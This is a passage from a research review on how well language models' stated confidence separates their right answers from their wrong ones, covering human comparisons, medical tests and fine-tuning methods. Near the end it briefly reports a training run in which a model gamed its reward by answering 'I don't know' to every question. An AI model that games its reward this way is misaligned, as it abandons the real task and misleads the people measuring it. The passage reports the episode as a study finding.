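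For a language model, the screen first discards refusals and any values that the software supplied. It then divides confidence into high and low and checks for four patterns:

| Pattern | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | At least 95% of errors have high confidence |
| Blanket withdrawal | At least 50% of right answers have low confidence |
| Inversion | Right answers have low confidence more often than errors do |
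| No detectable signal | The difference between right answers and errors could be chance |

A model is Invalid if it clearly shows one of the first three patterns, and Indeterminate if the evidence for one of them is too weak or if there is no detectable signal. Otherwise it is Valid. The check for a detectable signal is recent, and without it, a simulated model that kept a random 80 percent of its answers passed about half the time.

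On the keep-or-withdraw data, 15 models are Valid and only DeepSeek-R1 is Invalid. *Screen Before You Interpret* acknowledges that a simple significance test would have passed the same 15, but the screen also helps identify why a model failed. DeepSeek-R1 may need a different prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but harder questions are needed to tell whether its confidence is really uniform.

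The screen needs at least 35 errors to establish blanket confidence in a model that keeps every error, and 139 if the model keeps 95 percent of them. A model with 94 percent accuracy would have to answer about 600 questions to make 35 errors and about 2,300 to make 139. Ten of the 20 models made fewer than 35 errors. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only six models got the same verdict at least 90 percent of the time.

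With ratings from 0 to 100, the verdict also depends on the cutoff for "high" confidence. At a cutoff of 50, 24 of the 33 Atlas models are Invalid, because nearly all their ratings are above it. Raising the cutoff to 90 makes 28 of the models Valid. A Valid model may still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B is Valid at a cutoff of 95, but its AUROC is only 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. Users should therefore screen models at the cutoff they intend to use and also check the AUROC.

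Results from one format don't predict results from the other, and across 20 models the rank correlation between the two surveys is about zero. DeepSeek-R1 failed the screen on its withdrawals but has an AUROC of 0.769 with stated confidence on MMLU, while Gemma 3 12B did the reverse. The format may not be the only cause, because the surveys also used different questions and scores based on so few errors are noisy.

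### Informative ratings at the ceiling

The seven small models that Cacioli tested on trivia questions had AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.683, although on average 92 percent of their ratings were 95 or higher. An example with 1,000 answers shows how both can be true:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At the ceiling | 640 | 280 |
| Lower | 10 | 70 |

Here 92 percent of the answers share the top rating. Lower ratings go to 20 percent of the errors and 1.5 percent of the right answers, so the AUROC is 0.59. Seven in eight of the answers with lower ratings are wrong, but discarding them raises accuracy only from 65 to 70 percent, because 280 errors have the same top rating as the remaining right answers.

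Even if all 80 low ratings had belonged to errors, the AUROC would have been only 0.61. A higher value requires more ratings below the ceiling, or differences among the ceiling ratings that help separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that writes 100 for some answers and 95 for others may be separating them this way, although both count as ceiling ratings in the study.

The study's verdict that all seven models are Invalid deserves less weight than the ratings, because the study used an earlier version of the screen with a cutoff of 50 and cites a validation that Cacioli has since withdrawn. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* independently found near-maximum confidence in models of the same size, which supports the ceiling in the ratings.

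### Medical questions and the shortage of errors

Nazzal gave the 108 trials on Alzheimer's disease and depression to four other OpenAI models besides GPT-4.1-nano.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 94% | 6 or 7 | 0.87–0.88 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | Undefined |

Nazzal reports two slightly different results for GPT-4.1-nano, so the table gives both.

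GPT-5.5 has no score because it made no errors, and the AUROC is an average over errors. The value averaged for each error is the share of right answers with higher confidence, counting ties as half. Changing the confidence rating of a single error could therefore move the AUROC by as much as 0.25 for a model with four errors, but only by about 0.03 for one with 31. The table has too few errors to rank the three models that made four to seven, although GPT-5-nano does look worse than GPT-5.

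Ranjan and colleagues also leave the AUROC undefined if a model gives every answer the same confidence. Counting ties as half would give 0.5 in this case, which correctly describes ratings that carry no information. But if a model makes no errors, the AUROC can't be calculated, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

When a model makes no errors, its confidence can still be tested against the evidence. GPT-5.5's confidence varied with the strength and quality of the evidence in each case. In GPT-4.1-nano, missing information lowered confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information had no clear effect. The model did worst on moderately clear Alzheimer's cases with some signs of depression, where it was right in 4 of 9 trials with a mean confidence of 73 percent. Its overall AUROC of 0.88 does not show this weakness.

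Griot and colleagues (2025) had reached a much harsher conclusion in *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. According to Nazzal, they found that models could do well on ordinary medical questions and still fail to notice when the right answer was missing from the options or when a question had no answer. Their test, MetaMedQA, has 1,373 multiple-choice questions. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that it adds "None of the above" and "I don't know" to the usual options and includes questions about invented medical facts.

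Some of these questions concern the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist. *Could you be wrong* (2025) disputes the claim that a model lacks metacognition if it chooses an ordinary answer to them. When the paper's author asked ChatGPT whether such an answer could be wrong, it replied that the organ was fictional and explained the medical analogy behind its choice. This is some evidence that ChatGPT could recognise the problem, but it did so only after a prompt that most users wouldn't think to give.

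The two medical findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. A model could give 90 percent confidence to its right answers and 40 percent to every answer it invents for an impossible question. Its AUROC would be excellent, but it would never have chosen "I don't know". *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) measured both abilities on MetaMedQA, apparently with Nazzal's framework:

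| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 85% |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Noticed that the right answer was missing | 19% | 68% |
| Noticed that a question was unanswerable | 26% | 56% |

GPT-5.5 makes about 207 errors here, plenty for estimating an AUROC. It does far better than GPT-4.1-nano on every measure but still misses almost half of the unanswerable questions. GPT-4.1-nano's AUROC falls from about 0.88 on Nazzal's cases to 0.58 here, so its score on one narrow diagnostic choice poorly predicted how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on medical questions in general.

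Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. Mean expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases, where accuracy was highest, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where it was lowest. These results confirm that calibration varies by subject, but they don't show that discrimination does. A model that reported 95 percent confidence on every question would have an ECE of 0.04 in a specialty where it was right 91 percent of the time and 0.14 in one where it was right 81 percent of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5 in both.

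## Comparisons of models with people

A model's score is easier to interpret next to a human one, but people's M-ratios vary a lot from task to task. In *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, volunteers averaged 1.08 on a visual task and 0.73 on a memory task. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, with higher M-ratios for memory than for vision. Their 181 young adults did four two-choice tasks of 40 trials each: recognising words from pairs they had just studied, answering general-knowledge questions, deciding which of two circles contained more dots, and adding up digits while remembering letters. M-ratios were highest for word pairs and general knowledge, lower for adding digits, and by far the lowest for comparing dots.

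Some of this disagreement may be noise. The memory scores in the first study had a standard deviation of 0.81, which is larger than their mean, and 40 trials is very few for estimating an M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean found values of 0.65 to 0.90 for three models, similar to these human averages. But this doesn't show that the models judge their answers as well as people do, because the people did different tasks.

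A single human benchmark would make more sense if people had one general ability to judge their own answers. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, found that people who were good at judging their answers on one visual task were usually good at it on another, although their performance on the tasks showed no such link. The connection between vision and memory seems weaker. In *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, the M-ratios of 96 people on a visual and a memory task correlated at 0.31 when both tasks had two options. Mazancieux and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex impairs people's judgments of their visual decisions but not of their memories.

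In their own data, the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.28 for word pairs and dots to 0.69 for general knowledge and dots, and five of the six were clearly above zero. They conclude that people have both a general ability and more specific ones. These estimates come from a hierarchical fit, but when the researchers calculated each person's M-ratio separately, the correlation of 0.69 fell to 0.21, and only two of the six correlations were still significant. Short tests would produce such a drop even if the ability were fairly general. For example, if two scores each have a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 between them appears as 0.2.

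There is less evidence on this question for models. Liu and colleagues cite the study of open questions as an early sign that models' metacognitive efficiency depends on the subject, but its author later dropped the M-ratio.

### The same five tasks for people and chatbots

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same five tasks between late 2023 and March 2025. They typed the tasks into the free versions of the chatbots and asked for a confidence rating with every answer.

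In the first task, about 50 new people each week predicted the winners of the coming week's American football games. ChatGPT and Google's Bard did the same once a week, which gave only 134 and 150 predictions respectively. The second task was to predict the winners of nine Oscars, with five nominees each, on the day before the 2024 ceremony. In the third, people and chatbots guessed what quick amateur sketches depicted, as in Pictionary. Each chatbot did the Oscars task 15 times and the sketch task 30 times.

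| Task | Group | Accuracy | Pooled AUROC | Average individual AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 502 people | 61% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Football | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Football | Bard | 57% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Oscars | 106 people | 41% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Oscars | ChatGPT-3.5 | 58% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Oscars | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 68% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Sketches | 164 people | 62% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
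| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 63% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The pooled AUROC treats all the answers from a group as if one participant had given them. For the last column, the researchers calculated an AUROC for each person or chatbot run and averaged the results.

ChatGPT's lead on the Oscars is large by both measures, but all 15 runs covered the same nine awards, so a few different winners could have changed that lead. People's scores were highest on the sketches, perhaps because open-ended questions are hard to answer correctly by luck. Gemini recognised only about one sketch in 20, and it recognised none in 11 of its 30 runs, so AUROC could not be calculated for those runs.

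The last two tasks had two options per question, and each chatbot did them 100 times. One was a trivia game with questions whose answers are hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The other used data that was not online to ask about an unnamed university, for example whether one sports team had higher grades than another. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of an unbiased ideal observer with the same accuracy, assuming a continuous confidence scale and equally difficult questions.

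| Task | Group | Accuracy | Pooled AUROC | Average individual AUROC | Ideal AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 110 people | 52% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 63% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 0.62 | 0.62 | – |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Trivia | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| University | 110 people | 52% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
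| University | ChatGPT-4o | 54% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| University | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| University | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| University | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47% | 0.54 | 0.53 | – |

Steyvers and Peters object that Cash and colleagues did not control for accuracy, and the last column shows how much this matters. People did hardly better than chance on either task, so even perfect use of their evidence would have given them an AUROC of only about 0.52. We can therefore learn little from their low scores about how well they can judge their own answers. Sonnet's clear lead over people on the trivia may come mostly from its higher accuracy. Sonnet was also the most accurate on the university questions, but its AUROC there was well below the ideal value.

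A mix of easy and hard questions can raise the AUROC above the ideal values, so they aren't strict limits. This may be how Gemini reached 0.62 on the trivia while getting most of the questions wrong. The reported interval for that score, 0.59 to 0.64, is also too narrow. It is calculated as if Gemini's 2,200 answers were independent, but they are 100 attempts at each of the same 22 questions. If Gemini is very confident and wrong every time it answers one question, that mistake counts 100 times.

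### Pooled and individual scores

On the university questions, people have a lower pooled AUROC than Gemini (0.52 against 0.58), but the individual averages are both about 0.57. Differences in how people use the confidence scale could explain this. Suppose two people answer ten questions each:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6, all rated 90 | 4, all rated 80 | 1 |
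| Second person | 6, all rated 60 | 4, all rated 50 | 1 |
| Both pooled | 12 | 8 | 0.75 |

Each person's ratings separate their right answers from their wrong ones perfectly. But in the pooled data, the second person's right answers have lower ratings than the first person's wrong ones. This puts 24 of the 96 pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order, so the AUROC drops to 0.75. With 110 people of similar accuracy, only about 1 percent of the pairs come from the same person. The pooled AUROC then mostly measures whether a confident person is more likely to be right than a hesitant one, rather than how well each person's confidence separates their own right and wrong answers.

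Pooling should lower the measure much less for a chatbot than for people, because a chatbot's runs use the scale in similar ways. Before answering the university questions, people gave estimates of their total score with a standard deviation of 4.8 questions, while each chatbot's estimates varied by only about 1.

Differences in scale use can't explain every gap between the two columns, though. Haiku's pooled AUROC on the trivia was 0.48, but its runs averaged 0.57. The software may have caused this difference. Cash and colleagues used the R package pROC, which by default reverses the confidence scale for any participant whose errors have the higher median confidence, turning some scores below 0.5 into scores above it. For someone with nine right and six wrong football forecasts whose confidence was unrelated to accuracy, reversing the scale whenever that raised the score would produce an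 average AUROC of about 0.62 instead of 0.5. All three groups averaged almost exactly 0.62. If the researchers left the default in place, the individual averages are too high, at least in the shorter tasks.

The result of the comparison depends on which of the two columns is used. Cash and colleagues compared chatbots with people 14 times by each method. With pooled scores, the chatbots did better six times and never worse, counting one marginal result. With individual scores, they did better four times and worse four times, again counting one marginal result. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference, which is weak evidence of equality when the scores are this noisy. A better analysis would calculate each person's AUROC with the direction of the scale fixed in advance.

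### Estimates before and after the task

In the last three tasks, people and chatbots also did a short practice round with feedback, then estimated how many questions they would get right. They estimated again after answering, without having seen their results. The error columns show the average absolute difference between the estimated and actual scores.

| Task | Group | Score | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
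|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Sketches (20) | ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Sketches (20) | Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Trivia (22) | ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Trivia (22) | Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Trivia (22) | Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
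| Trivia (22) | Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| University (30) | ChatGPT | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| University (30) | Gemini | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| University (30) | Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| University (30) | Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Gemini recognised about one of the 20 sketches, but afterwards it estimated that it had recognised 14. Cash and colleagues conclude that people generally learn from doing a task, while most of the chatbots do not. They note Haiku as an exception because its estimates improved both times.

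A simpler explanation for the same numbers is that people may just feel less sure of themselves after a hard task, whatever their score. People and Haiku lowered their estimates after every task, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs. Lowering them helped people on the sketches and the university questions, where their estimates had started too high. On the trivia, people's estimates started close to the truth and fell to 9.7 right answers out of 22, fewer than coin flips would give. If people had learned something about their own performance, those who did well should have raised their estimates compared with those who did badly, but the averages can't show whether that happened.

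### Questions about Japan

Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about models in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026). They asked 87 Japanese speakers 60 questions about Japan, 20 in each of three formats, and put the same questions to GPT-4 in 87 separate runs. Both the participants and GPT-4 rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Format | Group | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | AUROC | Normalised information |
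|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | People | 73% | 78 | 57 | 0.70 | 21% |
| Two options | GPT-4 | 87% | 96 | 91 | 0.73 | 27% |
| Four options | People | 73% | 77 | 51 | 0.76 | 27% |
| Four options | GPT-4 | 88% | 96 | 99 | 0.40 | 9% |
| Open | People | 52% | 74 | 36 | 0.81 | 37% |
| Open | GPT-4 | 78% | 96 | 85 | 0.78 | 29% |

The overall AUROC was 0.76 for people and 0.63 for GPT-4. Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacks robust metacognitive abilities compared with people, or at least that its metacognition works very differently.

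These overall values match the averages of the three formats. The difference between people and GPT-4 comes entirely from the questions with four options, and without them both would average about 0.755. On those questions, GPT-4 was more confident in its errors than in its right answers, which is a serious fault if typical. But at 88 percent accuracy, a run of 20 questions contains only two or three errors.

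Suppose GPT-4 gets 18 answers right and two wrong in a run. It rates both errors and 14 of the right answers at 100, and the other four right answers lower. The AUROC is then 0.39, close to the observed average. If GPT-4 had given one of the two errors its lowest rating, the AUROC would have been 0.69. A single question, perhaps one with an ambiguous answer, can therefore move the score from well below chance to fairly normal.

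Repeating the test 87 times doesn't solve this. GPT-4's accuracy with four options varied between runs by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, less than one question, so it probably made mostly the same mistakes each time. The runs show quite precisely how GPT-4 behaves on these 20 questions but give little information about how it would behave on 20 others. The 87 people differ in what they know and make different mistakes. A significance test that treats the runs as 87 individuals gives an extremely small p-value for the difference, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

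In the two-option format, the AUROCs are almost equal, but GPT-4 does worse than people once accuracy is taken into account. An unbiased ideal observer with people's accuracy would score about 0.70, which is what people scored. One with GPT-4's accuracy would score about 0.83, well above GPT-4's actual score. GPT-4 does better than people on normalised information, but that measure also rises with accuracy. It is also inflated here because Yoshizawa and colleagues divided each participant's ratings into high and low at whichever point gave the most information. With 20 answers, even a dividing point fixed in advance would yield about 0.04 bits by chance, and choosing the best one adds to this. The choice probably raised people's scores more than GPT-4's, because people's ratings were more spread out.

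Across the 60 questions, average confidence also correlated with accuracy much more strongly for people (0.83) than for GPT-4 (0.33). However, averaging over 87 people removes many individual quirks, so the figure for people describes the group better than it does a typical member. When the researchers compared participants instead of questions, the correlations were about the same, at 0.53 for people and 0.57 for runs of GPT-4.

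The order of the formats may have helped people too. They answered the open questions first, then those with two options and finally those with four. In the researchers' example, the questions in all three formats are about Japan's largest lake, so an earlier question could remind people of an answer or make them think about it again. GPT-4 received each question without any memory of the others.

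The people took the test in autumn 2023 and GPT-4 took it in December 2025, when it was more than two years old and OpenAI had released GPT-5. GPT-4's high confidence in its errors agrees with what other studies found for models of that generation. The AUROC of 0.40 cannot be assumed to hold for current models, or even for GPT-4 on other four-option questions.

### The cues behind a confidence rating

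Cash and colleagues explain their results with a theory by the psychologist Asher Koriat, who distinguishes three kinds of cue that people use to judge their own performance. Some come from the task, such as a type of word that people know is hard to memorise. Others come from the circumstances, such as a word's position in a list, because people know they remember the last words better than those in the middle. The third kind comes from the experience of answering. For example, people tend to be more confident that a name is right if it comes to mind quickly and easily.

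A model almost certainly has cues of the first kind, because it can learn from its training text which kinds of question are difficult. It might have some of the second kind, such as when a prompt tells it to reconsider its answer. Cash and colleagues presume that models lack the third kind, because it depends on feelings. They suggest that this could give people an advantage when uncertainty comes from gaps in their own knowledge, and a smaller one when they predict events that nobody can know. Their individual scores fit this pattern loosely, since the chatbots never did worse than people when predicting football or the Oscars. But they call the idea highly speculative, partly because they ran the prediction tasks first, with older chatbots.

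A model may also have something like the third cue. Even if it feels nothing, the process of answering can leave useful traces. A model assigns a low probability to some of its answers, and it gives different answers to some questions when asked repeatedly. Steyvers and Peters compare this variation across repeated answers with another of Koriat's proposals, that people's certainty reflects how much the candidate answers in their minds agree. If he is right, people and models could both get confidence from consistency.

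Zhang and colleagues found a weak correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities, which suggests that models often make little use of these traces when they state their confidence. Ranjan and colleagues found some evidence of a link in a simpler case, when they tested whether models remember the source of a word. Models that had copied the word wrongly were less confident in their answer about its source, although this effect disappeared in longer conversations.

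### Similar scores and similar processes

Steyvers and Peters list several other similarities between people and models. Both tend to be overconfident, and both translate words such as "probably" into percentages in roughly the same way. People have access to their own thoughts that others lack, and some experiments suggest that a model can predict its own behaviour better than it can predict another model's.

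Confidence may arise differently in people and models. Many researchers think that people form a second, separate assessment of the evidence behind a decision. A model may not do this unless its design includes such a step or a prompt asks for it. When interpreting a speaker's uncertain statement, models are also worse than people at keeping their own beliefs apart from the speaker's. Overconfidence may have different causes too. In people, it can be a sensible strategy if doubt has harmful consequences, while in models it may come from the training data.

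Cash and colleagues argue that similar scores don't imply similar processes. A chatbot might just imitate the confidence that people express about such questions in its training text. They also compared average confidence on each item. For the sketches, people and ChatGPT were confident about the same words, with a correlation of 0.88. For the trivia, the correlation was only 0.17, and chatbots resembled each other much more than they resembled people. This difference between the tasks would be odd if people and chatbots judged their answers in the same way, but different knowledge could also cause it. For example, two people from different countries might be sure of different trivia answers while judging them in the same way.

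The opposite view is that the process behind confidence matters less than what the confidence achieves. Researchers already accept this kind of indirect evidence from animals. Steyvers and Peters mention rats that wait longer for a reward after a decision that is more likely to be right, and researchers call this confidence without first asking whether rats think about their choices as humans do. For someone deciding which of a chatbot's answers to check, an AUROC equal to people's on the same questions is good enough, even if the chatbot's ratings come from imitation. But imitation may stop working on unfamiliar questions, where the training text contains no expressions of doubt to copy.

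Newer models may also have abilities that these comparisons missed. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 could describe how it weighed different factors in a decision about as well as people can, while GPT-4o could not. This is a reason not to assume that results from the chatbots of 2023 to early 2025 apply to newer models. It doesn't establish that GPT-5's confidence is as informative as a person's, because explaining a decision is different from knowing whether it was right.

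An experiment could test whether a model's confidence reflects anything specific to the model. Researchers could take ChatGPT's answers to the sketches and replace its confidence rating for each one with people's average confidence for the same sketch. If people's ratings separated ChatGPT's right answers from its errors just as well, its own ratings might reflect only how clear the drawings were. The correlation of 0.88 suggests that people's ratings would do well. The same test would work on people, whose confidence may also depend more on the drawing than on anything specific to them.

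## Training experiments and what they teach a model

Further training can improve how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The size of the improvement is harder to establish, because training can also change the model's overall confidence and its answers. New answers can raise the AUROC even if the model's ability to assess them has not improved, as in the earlier example where a higher temperature added errors that were easy to detect.

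### Learning from repeated answers

A model can supply its own training targets. If it names the same city all ten times it answers a question, the answer is more likely to be right than if it names five different cities. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used this consistency to train GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B:

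1. They asked each question ten times and recorded the commonest answer and its share of the ten.
2. They replaced this share with the accuracy of all answers that had the same share. In their example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, an answer given eight times out of ten gets a target of only 0.35.
3. They added random noise of up to 0.05 and trained the model to write the commonest answer followed by the resulting number.

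The model learns to repeat its own usual answer, whether right or wrong, so this training shouldn't teach it new facts. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on the first three question sets together. The last three sets were new to it. LegalBench contains legal reasoning questions. The "Information" column gives normalised metacognitive information.

| Question set | AUROC | ECE | Information | Accuracy |
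|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.04 | 0% to 7% | 30% to 33% |
| GSM8K | 0.53 to 0.77 | 0.75 to 0.06 | 0% to 17% | 21% to 20% |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.42 to 0.08 | 5% to 30% | 49% to 48% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 8% to 19% | 81% to 78% |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.18 | 10% to 13% | 69% to 68% |
| LegalBench | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.33 to 0.20 | 1% to 7% | 58% to 62% |

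Sensitivity rose on all six question sets while accuracy changed by no more than four points, so changes in the answers can't explain most of the gain. The gain was much smaller on the new sets. On TruthfulQA, sensitivity improved but calibration got worse, perhaps because of how the training questions were selected. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions that the model had answered the same way all ten times, which lowered its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro training questions from 54 to 31 percent. A model trained on these harder questions may learn to report confidence that is too low for TruthfulQA, where it is right about 80 percent of the time.

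The selection also makes the initial calibration look worse than it would on ordinary questions. Before training, the model's confidence on MMLU-Pro averaged about 91 percent. At the full set's accuracy of 54 percent, that confidence would give an ECE of about 0.37 instead of 0.61.

The gain in information on TriviaQA is probably exaggerated too. The untrained model mostly gave confidence ratings such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the calculation sorts ratings into bins one tenth wide, so it treats 0.90 and 0.95 as the same. AUROC uses the difference between them, and it was already 0.75 before training.

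Without the second step, GPT-4.1-mini learned to report the raw share of matching answers. Its AUROC on the training subjects was about the same as with the full method, but its ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. The second step replaces shares with accuracies, which changes the numbers much more than their order. The gain in sensitivity therefore came from consistency, and about half of the gain in calibration did too. The other half came from the graded answers. The noise in the third step affected neither sensitivity nor calibration, although it increased the number of different ratings on TriviaQA from 12 to 81.

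The trained model states its confidence after a single answer, which takes far less computation than generating ten answers and measuring their consistency. On the test questions, the consistency of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA. The trained model's ratings came close to this on the first two and exceeded it on TriviaQA, with 0.86. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of consistency, and the model may have learned to smooth out the noise. It may also have learned which kinds of trivia question it tends to get right.

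Llama's results were similar but less consistent. Its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.71 on MetaMedQA, but only from 0.66 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA, where its ECE more than doubled. Training on one subject alone could also reduce accuracy in another. After training on trivia, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but its accuracy fell from 21 to 6 percent, so the higher AUROC is poor evidence of better self-monitoring.

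### Rating one answer or choosing between two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also showed the models two questions at a time and asked which they were more likely to answer correctly. In training, the question with the more consistent answers counted as the right choice. The score is the share of pairs in which the model picks that question, so chance is 0.5, as with AUROC.

If both tasks relied on the same internal estimate of confidence, and training improved it, training on either task should help with the other. The table gives simple averages over the three new question sets, using AUROC for the ratings.

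| Training | GPT, ratings | GPT, comparisons | Llama, ratings | Llama, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Ratings | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Comparisons | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Neither kind of training helped with the other task. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn two distinct routines instead of two ways of expressing the same uncertainty, but this seems too strong, because a model could have a single estimate of its uncertainty and learn to express it only in the format it practises. The averages also measure transfer to a new task and new subjects at once. On MMLU-Pro, a training subject, training on comparisons raised the AUROC of GPT's ratings from 0.52 to 0.60. But Llama's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.73 to 0.67 after the same kind of training, so transfer is unreliable even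 on familiar subjects.

Training on both tasks gave the best ratings in both models. It also gave the best comparisons in GPT, but Llama's comparisons were better after training on comparisons alone. The joint training probably included more examples, which might account for part of its advantage. GPT's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 81 to 75 percent, so some of the rise in AUROC there could come from new errors that are easier to detect.

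### Rewarding a model for knowing what it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses no target ratings. Its method, ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), makes random changes to a model and moves it towards the changes that work:

1. Make 32 copies of the model and add a small random change to all the weights of each copy.
2. Give every copy 256 trivia questions in two separate conversations. One prompt asks for the answer, and the other asks only whether the model knows it, "Yes" or "No".
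3. Award 2 points for a right answer with "Yes", 1 for a right answer with "No", 1 for a wrong answer with "No", and 0 for a wrong answer with "Yes".
4. Move the original weights a small step towards the changes in the high-scoring copies and away from those in the low-scoring ones.
5. Repeat this 750 times.

The fourth step follows the formula

new weights = old weights + α × (1/32) × Σ F_i × ε_i

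where ε_i is the random change in copy i, F_i is that copy's score in standard deviations from the average, and α sets the size of the step. Because the two prompts are in separate conversations, the model says whether it knows the answer without seeing what it would write.

The points reward correct answers as well as self-knowledge. When the researchers rewarded only agreement between the model's "Yes" or "No" and the result, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question and earn the reward by correctly reporting that it didn't know the answer.

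The main measure is type-2 d', with "Yes" as high confidence. For AUROC, the researchers used the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". These are the results for three Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA:

| Parameters | Type-2 d' | AUROC | Type-2 d' implied by AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.20 to 0.93 | 0.672 to 0.751 | 0.63 to 0.96 | 43% to 42% |
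| 3 billion | 0.29 to 1.02 | 0.601 to 0.755 | 0.36 to 0.98 | 36% to 51% |
| 7 billion | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.676 to 0.747 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 50% to 61% |

Type-2 d' can change just because a model's cutoff for saying "Yes" moves, so part of its rise might come from such a shift. AUROC provides a check because moving the cutoff doesn't change the order of the probabilities. The fourth column converts each AUROC into a type-2 d' by assuming that confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with the same spread.

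By this estimate, less than half of the smallest model's gain in type-2 d' reflects a better ranking. Before training, its probabilities already separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, but its "Yes" and "No" answers separated them poorly. It answered "Yes" for 58 percent of the questions it got right, both before and after training, but its "Yes" rate for those it got wrong fell from 50 to 23 percent. The poor separation before training could have come from a badly placed cutoff or from randomness in the choice between "Yes" and "No". In the 3-billion-parameter model, more than four fifths of the gain also appears in the AUROC, and in the 7-billion-parameter model nearly all of it does.

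A shift in criterion therefore can't explain the whole improvement in these three models. The researchers report no AUROC for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, so a shift might still explain the whole rise in their type-2 d', from 0.04 to 0.92 and from 0.20 to 0.89 respectively.

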